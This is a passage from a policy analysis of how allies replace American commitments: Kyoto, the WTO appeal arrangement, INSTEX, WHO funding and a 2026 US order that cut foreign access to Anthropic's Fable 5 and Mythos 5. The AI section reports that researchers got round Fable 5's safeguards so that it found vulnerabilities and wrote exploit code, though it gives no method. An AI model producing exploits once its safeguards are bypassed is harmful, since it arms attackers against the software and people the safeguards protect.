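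The case against such an arsenal is stronger, mainly because a country would be vulnerable in the years before it worked. Germany, Poland and the other candidates have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Germany did so again in the treaty that allowed its reunification. A country that broke this promise could lose its allies' support before it had a nuclear weapon, and Russia would have a reason to attack during that time. Its neighbours might also want nuclear weapons, and every new arsenal adds to the risk of an accident or a false alarm.

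A small first arsenal might also be easy to destroy. A few bombs at one or two air bases would tempt Russia to strike first and their owner to use them early. Submarines would be safer but slow to build. Britain has decades of experience and American missiles to put in its submarines, yet it began building the first of its new class in 2016 and does not expect it in service until the early 2030s. Even with submarines, a Polish president would face the same difficulty as a French one in responding to a limited attack, since using nuclear weapons to recover a border town would put Warsaw at risk.

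Polish officials have instead asked to host American nuclear weapons. This would be much faster than Poland building its own, but the United States would still decide whether to use them.

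## Treaties and institutions that lost the United States

Governments have already had to run civilian treaties and institutions without the United States, though France and Britain may never have to replace its nuclear guarantee. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, disabled the appeal court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019, and completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The remaining members kept rules and procedures going at little expense, as Keohane would expect of regimes that lose their leading state. They replaced some of the money, but not American power over countries and companies outside the arrangement.

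### Kyoto and the 55% rule

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Under Article 25 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UN Treaty Collection), the treaty could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

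The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Australia for 2.1%. As long as the United States took part, countries with up to 45% of the total could refuse without stopping the treaty, so Russia and Japan could not have blocked it together. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. That left 63.9% of the total, so the treaty could still take effect only if the other countries that refused held no more than 8.9%.

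| Countries that refuse | Highest share that can still ratify | Can the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Bush had therefore given Russia a veto. Japan could not veto alone, but it needed only one partner of moderate size to do so, and it was negotiating alongside Canada and Australia.

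Japan and Russia both used their bargaining position in the talks over forests. The Kyoto Protocol let countries count carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, and in July 2001 governments meeting in Bonn agreed on a maximum for each country. Japan got 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, nearly 4% of its base-year emissions, so forests could cover more than half of its 6% target cut. Russia got 17.6 million tonnes, then asked for more and got 33 million at Marrakesh that November. Russia hardly needed this allowance to meet its own target, because its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level after the Soviet economy collapsed, but it could sell whatever it did not use. Governments also put off deciding whether penalties for missing a target would be legally binding.

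European negotiators refused generous forest credits in November 2000, when the United States was among the countries asking for them. Eight months later they accepted the credits to save the protocol. The United Nations, in its legal history of the protocol, describes the Marrakesh decisions as the rules that led to the later ratifications. Some of those rules would have been necessary anyway, so not all of them were concessions made because the United States left.

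Japan ratified in June 2002, but Russia had not yet done so. *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories* names Iceland as the 55th state to ratify, which met the first condition and left only the emissions test. By 2004 the countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2% of the 1990 total, and they could not reach 55% without Russia or the United States. Russia also wanted to join the WTO and needed the European Union's consent. The two sides agreed on terms in May 2004, and the EU accepted a slower rise in Russian domestic gas prices than it had wanted. President Vladimir Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this would help ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

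The American exit made Russia's surplus emission rights less valuable, because the United States would probably have been their biggest buyer. It also made Russia's signature more valuable.

The treaty took effect nearly four years after the United States rejected it. By then it had weaker targets and no limit on the largest emitter. It also could do little to keep members in or make them meet their targets. Canada, on course to miss its target, gave notice in 2011 that it would leave, and faced no penalty. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, did not take legal effect until the last day of 2020, and Russia and Japan had already declined to take part.

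### An appeal court for those who want one

A WTO panel rules first on each trade dispute, and the losing government could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which needed three judges to hear a case. WTO members appoint these judges by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, created rules that governments had never agreed to, and treated their own past rulings as precedents. It refused to approve new judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear new appeals.

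By blocking the appeal stage, Washington also let losing governments avoid panel rulings from the first stage. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

In April 2020, less than five months after the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, the EU and a group of other members notified the WTO of a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It rests on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which had always allowed two governments to choose arbitration, so the founders needed no new treaty and therefore no American consent.

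WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains the procedure. When a dispute between two participants reaches a panel, they sign an agreement to settle any appeal by arbitration. A government that dislikes the conclusions can ask the panel to suspend its work shortly before it circulates the final report. Either side then has 20 days to appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, have 90 days to issue an award. The award binds both governments without a vote by the other WTO members, and the winner can use the WTO's ordinary enforcement rules, including retaliation.

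Cambodia joined the WTO arbitration arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 states. China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil belong, but the United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea do not. The 60.4% overstates the arrangement's reach because it includes participants' trade with non-participants such as the United States, and the arrangement covers only disputes between participants. If participants traded with everyone in proportion to size, only about 36% of world trade would be between participants.

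WTO Plurilaterals lists two awards. In 2022 arbitrators largely sided with the EU against Colombian duties on frozen fries. In 2025 arbitrators reversed parts of a panel decision in an EU complaint about how China treats patents. Turkey is not a participant, but it and the EU settled a pharmaceuticals case through a similar one-off arbitration.

The arrangement has produced two awards in six years, but a working appeal court also affects cases that never reach it. Costa Rica, for example, accepted without appeal a panel ruling on avocados that mostly favoured Mexico. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who has studied whether the arrangement gets round the American blockade, found that participants had imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. That is encouraging, though governments that sign up for binding appeals may be ones that would have imposed fewer barriers anyway.

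The arrangement cannot bind outsiders because its authority comes from consent. If the EU wins a panel case against the United States, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. In the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), ministers from the participating governments claimed a binding system only for disputes "among us". Even a participant has to agree to arbitration again in each dispute, so its original promise to use it is only a political commitment.

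The EU and Brazil have tried another way of dealing with outsiders. They changed their own laws so that they can retaliate when a government loses before a panel and then blocks the outcome by filing an appeal that no judges are available to hear. This restores some pressure, but it works best for a large market facing a smaller one, and appeals were supposed to protect small countries from that imbalance. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the WTO's attempt to start selecting new judges for the 100th time, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

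### One payment to Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and brought American sanctions back. They included secondary sanctions, under which foreign companies that do business with Iran can lose access to American banks and markets, even if their own governments allow the business. The Europeans could meet their commitments to Iran only if trade continued.

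In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a company meant to let firms trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. Suppose a German firm sells medicine worth €1 million to Iran, and an Italian firm buys Iranian pistachios for the same amount. INSTEX would have the Italian importer pay the German exporter. A partner company in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio exporter, so no bank would have to make a payment across the border.

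The method works only as far as imports and exports balance. Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its sanctions waivers, and after that it sold Iran far more than it bought. INSTEX needed euros to cover the difference, but European governments never found a way to provide them, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had co-written the first public proposal for such a company.

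INSTEX completed its only transaction in March 2020, for about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medicine. The EU had exported nearly €11 billion of goods to Iran in 2017, about 20,000 times as much.

The choice facing a European company explains most of this. Staying in Iran makes sense only if the profit it expects there is larger than its expected US profit multiplied by the chance of losing its American business. The EU's exports to the United States in 2017 were roughly 35 times its exports to Iran. With equal profit margins, a company with that mix of customers should leave Iran once it thinks the chance is above about 3%, and Washington didn't have to punish many companies to make a risk of that size believable.

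The French oil company Total, for example, explained in 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, while it had spent less than €40 million on its gas project in Iran. It asked for an American waiver, did not get one, and left. The EU had meanwhile forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but it could not replace the American market for them. INSTEX didn't address this problem either, since a payment channel is of little use to a company that has decided not to sell. Banks avoided handling payments even for food and medicine, which American law exempted from the sanctions.

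European governments shared the same fear. Bourse & Bazaar reports that finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to help INSTEX because it was meant to blunt American sanctions, and that its first managing director left because American officials had called it a sanctions-busting scheme. In 2021 INSTEX began seeking a French banking licence, which could have let it handle payments that private banks refused, but its owners halted the attempt early in 2022.

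The ten governments that by then owned INSTEX voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023. Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran, which they said had blocked every transaction after the first despite strong demand from European exporters (British foreign ministry, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX*, 2023). An Iranian spokesman replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States (Financial Tribune, *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*).

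I think both accounts are partly right, but they explain different things. Iran's refusal explains why there was one transaction and not, say, fifty. American control of markets explains why Europe could offer only small sales of medicine to a country that had expected to sell oil and attract investment, and why Iran lost so little by refusing.

The agreement's procedures lasted much better than its economic benefits did. In 2020 the United States tried to use a clause that let participants restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. Nearly all the Security Council's members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used the same clause successfully in 2025, though they had lost most of their ability to reward Iran under the agreement.

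### The WHO's money

The WHO had to replace American funding after the United States withdrew. The United States contributed $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than any other donor, according to the WHO's *United States of America* (2024). President Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect a year later. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement on the website of the CDC, the American public health agency, the government cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states. By then the government had stopped all funding and withdrawn its staff.

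The WHO's other members agreed in May 2025 to pay 20% more in compulsory dues, which brings in about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Over two years that is $180 million, or 14% of what the United States gave in 2022 and 2023. Much of the increase was not a response to the American exit, since the WHO (2025) traces it to a 2022 plan to raise dues in steps until they cover half the core budget by 2030–31. Members still went ahead with the plan in a bad year. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its board that without the increase "we would have been in a far worse situation than we are" (UN News, 2026).

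The WHO adjusted mostly by doing less. It cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the funding gap in the smaller budget then shrank from $1.7 billion in May 2025 to $420 million a year later. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 people had left by mid-March 2026 and that the WHO had abolished 1,232 posts. In late 2025 a spokesperson had expected the workforce to shrink by up to 22%, depending on how many vacancies the WHO filled (The New Arab, *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows*). Headquarters went from 76 departments to 34. The WHO protected the African region somewhat, cutting its base budget by 14%, from $1.326 billion to $1.139 billion, compared with about 21% for the organization as a whole (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *Programme Budget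 2026–2027*, 2025).

Donors to the WHO can also restrict what their money pays for. The WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that the base budget was 96% funded in March 2025, yet the organisation could not pay for all its existing staff. Late dues had left it dependent on donations that governments had earmarked for particular projects.

The WHO was even shorter of money for emergencies. In May 2026 its emergency operations needed another $553 million, and the fund that pays for the first days of an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. Sassmannshausen quotes Maria Van Kerkhove, the head of its pandemic department, as calling the fund "dangerously low" while the WHO was dealing with an Ebola outbreak.

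No large donor has replaced the United States. Germany, the second-largest donor in 2022–23, plans further cuts to global health spending and only a slight rise in its WHO dues (Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*). In May 2025, China promised $500 million over five years, which would be $100 million a year, less than a sixth of the American average. According to a Taiwanese press report, observers could find no record of payment 17 months later (林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*), though China may have paid without a public record.

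The WHO couldn't collect the dues the United States owed when it left. According to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, these came to $260.6 million for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO argues that the United States must pay them before it can legally leave. The usual penalty for arrears is loss of the right to vote, which matters little to a country that has already left. Washington has since signed some 15 health agreements directly with other countries, mostly in Africa, worth an estimated $16 billion, so it still has considerable influence over health ministries that depend on its money.

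### Disease surveillance

The damage to the WHO's flu surveillance is harder to measure than the damage to its budget, because nobody can count the viruses that go untested. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has been one of the WHO's influenza centres since 1956. Countries send it thousands of virus samples, which experts use to choose the strains for the next vaccine. By November 2025 countries were sharing fewer samples with the WHO's centres, according to Michigan Public (2025), but WHO officials would not disclose how many fewer. Similar centres in London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing can do some of the CDC's work. The United States stands to lose too, because the network normally sends the CDC about a dozen viruses a year for use in making pandemic vaccines.

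Measles surveillance depended on US funding. The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network has more than 700 laboratories and tests about 500,000 samples a year for $8 million (Bloomberg's *The US Is Withdrawing From Global Health at a Dangerous Time* (2025)). The CDC had been one of its largest funders. After it stopped paying, Kate O'Brien, the WHO's head of immunisation, said in March 2025 that the network was "under severe threat of collapse" (Michigan Public (2025)). The WHO Foundation, a separate charity, began emergency fundraising for the network, according to Pharmaceutical Executive.

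The network's budget is less than a tenth of what the rise in dues brings in each year, so the other members could easily afford it. But the extra dues also had to cover many other losses, and small technical programmes have few defenders when budgets are set. Surveillance is also partly a weakest-link good, like the sea wall. If the laboratory in one poor country closes, an outbreak there can spread to neighbouring countries before anyone identifies it, however good their laboratories are.

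### What the remaining members could charge

| | What the others had to replace | Time | Cost to them | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Enough ratifications | Nearly 4 years | Forest credits and easier trade terms | Limits on American emissions |
| WTO | Appeals | Under 5 months, for participants | Very little | Binding appeals against outsiders |
| Iran | The benefits of trade | 22 months to the only payment | Little money, much diplomacy | Nearly all the trade |
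| WHO | Money and technical work | Partly replaced after 16 months | $90 million a year and a smaller WHO | Emergency reserves, American laboratories and data |

Kyoto and the WTO arrangement both set rules, but Kyoto took nearly ten times as long to take effect. It could not bind anyone until countries responsible for a fixed share of emissions had joined, so when the largest member left, the next largest could demand concessions in return for joining. The trade arrangement had no minimum and began with the governments that were ready, so neither a large country like Brazil nor a small one like Iceland could delay it by staying out.

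However, a minimum protects each country from cutting emissions while its competitors do nothing, just as three allies can hold together if each contributes only when the others do. The trade arrangement did not need this protection because two governments can settle a dispute fairly whether or not a third joins them. Where members do need it, they could set the minimum low enough to be met without the largest member and one other. Kyoto's would have had to be about 46%, which would have left Russia with much less bargaining power.

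Iran gained less from the American exit from the nuclear deal than Russia had from the American exit from the Kyoto Protocol, even though the Europeans badly wanted Iran to stay in. From July 2019 Iran broke the deal's nuclear limits one at a time and demanded more trade at each step. The EU had been able to offer Russia things it controlled, such as forest credits and its consent to WTO membership, but it couldn't deliver the trade Iran wanted because that depended on companies that feared the United States.

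## The 2026 suspension of foreign access to leading American AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. European firms had given up trading with Iran because they feared losing their American customers and banks, but this order took away something allies were getting from the United States itself. The department lifted the order 18 days later, so the allies never had to replace the models. If the order had lasted, they could have switched to freely available models that were several months behind. Those would have been good enough for much routine security work, but not for testing American models before release or for seeing what attackers would soon be able to do.

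### From an invitation to a ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding exploitable flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, including Canada, Japan, India and seven members of the European Union.

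On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington and took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

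| 2026 | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Organisations in more than 15 countries join Project Glasswing | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come out | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Foreign users of both models need a licence | Commerce Department |
| 12 June | Both models go offline worldwide | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for listed American organisations | Commerce Department |
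| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 organisations instead of the public | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 end | Commerce Department |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 comes out without prior British testing | Anthropic, according to press reports |

It is unclear exactly what the foreign Glasswing partners lost. Anthropic announced that its other models would stay available, which, read literally, included Mythos Preview, the version it had offered them on 2 June. But the passage of Lutnick's letter quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) covered "the Mythos or Fable models" without specifying a version.

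### Orders, requests and choices

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, received a government request rather than an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its new models and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, saying it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them".

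OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Lutnick had threatened its competitor with criminal and civil penalties two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think an order might follow. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and that it later lifted this restriction too.

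In September Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the *Financial Times* and mentions fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. If the report is right, British testers lost early access to the model because of a company's decision, without any export control.

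Allies need different remedies for the two situations. A February 2026 Chatham House paper recommended that middle powers negotiate formal partnerships with leading AI companies, offering specialised skills in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. (Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth or technology to matter in AI.) Such a contract might have secured Mythos 5.1 for British testers. It would not have helped in June, because the US government prevented Anthropic from serving foreign customers it wanted to keep serving.

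### The legal basis and the stated reasons

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power in the 2018 act before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

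Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason. Reuters reported that he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in hostile countries, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports could both be accurate if the letter named the risk, as the regulation requires, but gave no facts to support it.

Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had prompted the suspension by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the government had barred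 foreigners from using capabilities they could get from other models.

However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the letter contained no technical details against which to check its account. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, repeats press reports that the bypass gave access to Fable's unrestricted hacking abilities. That would be much more serious than what Anthropic described.

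The legal argument is about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology, and points out that the department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is probably that a developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, a process called distillation, and so gain some of that model's abilities. But the rules do not count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a program in the form that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

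On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

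Legal doubts did little to help the allies. Anthropic complied on the evening it received the letter. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but by then foreign users had been without the models for 11 days, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The allies also had to guess the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute may partly explain why the government acted so severely in June. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about hacking in general. Ukraine had the same difficulty with Starshield that autumn, when it could not tell whether to lobby a company or a government.

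### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Fable 5 remained restricted. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced customers everywhere.

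Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign users of Mythos 5 came last. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other partners, domestic and foreign. The next day it announced that it had restored access to both models, but did not mention those partners.

At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give American officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside computing power for the government's research. It promised allied governments nothing comparable, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

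### What the allies depended on

Foreign partners used these models mainly to find and repair flaws in software. By early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. But people still had to verify each flaw, report it and distribute a repair, and this work had become slower than finding the flaws. An organisation with hundreds of known flaws to fix can therefore lose access to the model for three weeks without falling far behind. Over a year it would fall much further behind, especially as many partners also used the model to write the repairs.

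Testing models for danger is harder to replace. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, along with American officials and private organisations. If it loses access to an American model, testing a French or Chinese one won't show what the American model can do or how easily somebody can get round its safeguards. The allied government then has to trust American testers or the developer, much as allies rely on equipment somebody else controls for early warning of missile launches.

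Access to the best model also gives a government some notice of what attackers will soon have. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A bank or electricity company that can already test such a model has that long to prepare. A freely available model gives no such notice, because attackers can download it the same day.

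### How the allies responded

Members of the House of Lords questioned the British government about the ban on 16 June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister replied that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. The minister also pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, with £500 million for AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. Early access had let Britain look for dangers before release, but it gave the government no say in whether British users could keep the models.

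President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the G7 summit at Évian that month, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Amodei could not have restored French access without a licence from Lutnick. The European Union was in a similar position. It can set conditions for selling a model in Europe but cannot make Washington permit the sale.

Pressure from Americans may have helped the allies more than their own efforts did. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, but their complaints had less influence in Washington than those of American companies.

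This support arose partly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American customers lost the models too and wanted them back. If developers learn to check nationality quickly, a future order could spare American customers, and the allies would have fewer people in Washington arguing their case. The exemption of 26 June already favoured Americans in this way, returning Mythos 5 to selected American organisations while most foreign ones waited.

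### Substitutes that are months behind

The nearest substitutes in June were other American models, which Lutnick could have restricted with another letter. Open-weight models are an alternative that no government can switch off, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

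Knowing how many months the weaker model lags gives little idea of what it can't do. Researchers often measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. When the best model can do a job that takes an expert ten hours, the substitute can do one that takes about five and a half hours if it is four months behind, or three and a half if it is seven months behind.

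Recent models have improved faster than this trend, so the gap may be larger. If the doubling time were three months, the same lags would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times shorter. The estimates also assume the lag stays constant, but a ban could lengthen it. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models by querying them in bulk. If open-weight developers rely on this, cutting off foreign users would also slow the development of the models allies would have to fall back on.

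A model a few months behind could still be adequate for repairing flaws. The defender mostly needs to find the flaws that attackers can find, and most attackers would be using the same freely available models. An older model would be inadequate against a hostile state that had stolen or built a better one.

Europe's own models offer less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* counts three notable European models for 2024, compared with 40 American and 15 Chinese. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. None of the rival models Anthropic named in its June comparison was European, though the company was not attempting a complete survey.

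Computing power is a large part of the problem. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. Even a coalition of every middle power would have started with less than a seventh of American capacity. This comparison slightly overstates the coalition's disadvantage, because several competing companies share the American total. The figures are also more than a year old.

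### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the best policy for a middle power depends on how fast the leading models improve and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Improvement can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four possible worlds.

In "Chokepoint World", AI progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead of the rest. One company or a few develop systems that others can't easily copy, because the best results require enormous computing power and the leaders have learned to prevent distillation. American export controls on chips keep China behind. The United States then has a motive and the means to ration access, and allies lobby for the higher tiers. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of such a regime in the events of June.

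They call the other three worlds "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". "Tiered Access" fits slow progress with a large gap, when Washington would have time to decide who gets what. "Transform or Die" suggests fast progress that is cheaply available to everyone, where the danger is adapting too late. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small gap, when a country could let others pay for the research and gain by using the results well.

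These two variables are partly connected, as the article acknowledges, because training with ever more computing power may both speed up progress and favour the leader. Faster progress also makes a given delay a greater disadvantage, even if the followers never fall further behind in time. The leading model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as a model seven months behind if that length doubles every 4.7 months, but only 1.5 times as long if it doubles once a year.

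The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly place the world in one quadrant. Progress was fast, but Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within a year. A ban would then deny allies a head start for some months before losing most of its effect. If the leaders stop distillation, a ban would stay effective for longer and hurt allies more. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open and favour measures that help in several of the quadrants, particularly a strong position in the supply chain.

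### Proposals to build a model together

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks middle powers should build a leading model of their own. Reed, summarising an interview with him, reports that he puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That is about $125 billion a year, roughly three times the annual cost IISS gave for replacing America's main conventional forces in Europe. Britain's £1.6 billion is less than 0.5% of the $500 billion.

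*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes modelling the project on the American companies. It would be a company, as independent as possible, that hires top engineers, gives them a great deal of computing power and leaves them alone. Each government would appoint one "czar" to deal with it. This design suits a best-shot good such as a leading model. Leicht compares the model to a warplane, which a government buys because it wants to have one, not to earn its money back.

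The money would be hard to raise on those terms. Ministers can show voters a warplane, and they know roughly what it will do for 30 years. A model may be out of date within months, so the coalition would have to keep paying after the first four years. The leading models would also keep improving while the coalition built its own. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in four years. That trend is unlikely to last that long, but a project that aimed only to match the models of 2026 would produce something that anyone could already download.

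American retaliation is a more immediate danger. Leicht thinks Washington might impose tariffs, cut off intelligence as it did to Ukraine in 2025, block exports of Nvidia's chips or restrict access to American programming tools. The project would need those chips and tools most in its first years, before it had its own model. A country that starts building its own nuclear weapons is vulnerable in the same way before the weapons are ready. Leicht argues that members should counter by threatening to withhold machines and materials that the American chip industry needs.

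The members would also have to trust one another. Somebody has to host the data centres, and the host government could do to its partners what Lutnick did to America's allies. A treaty could forbid this, and spreading the chips across several countries would reduce the risk, but training is easier with the chips in one place. Smaller members might reasonably worry that they would still be dependent, only on a different country.

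Even a successful project would replace only some of what the allies lost in June. It could find software flaws and would show governments what capabilities attackers might have in a few months, but it would not let British testers examine the next American model. It would also add another developer at the leading edge, making agreed restraint harder, since such restraint works only if every capable developer takes part.

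*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that the United States may need help from Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay ahead of China, and that they should give it in exchange for continued access to the best models and to new military technology. The hard part, according to the essay, is securing that access, because it is unclear what Britain could do if the United States accepted the help and later refused.

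## When a leading developer drops a shared safety commitment

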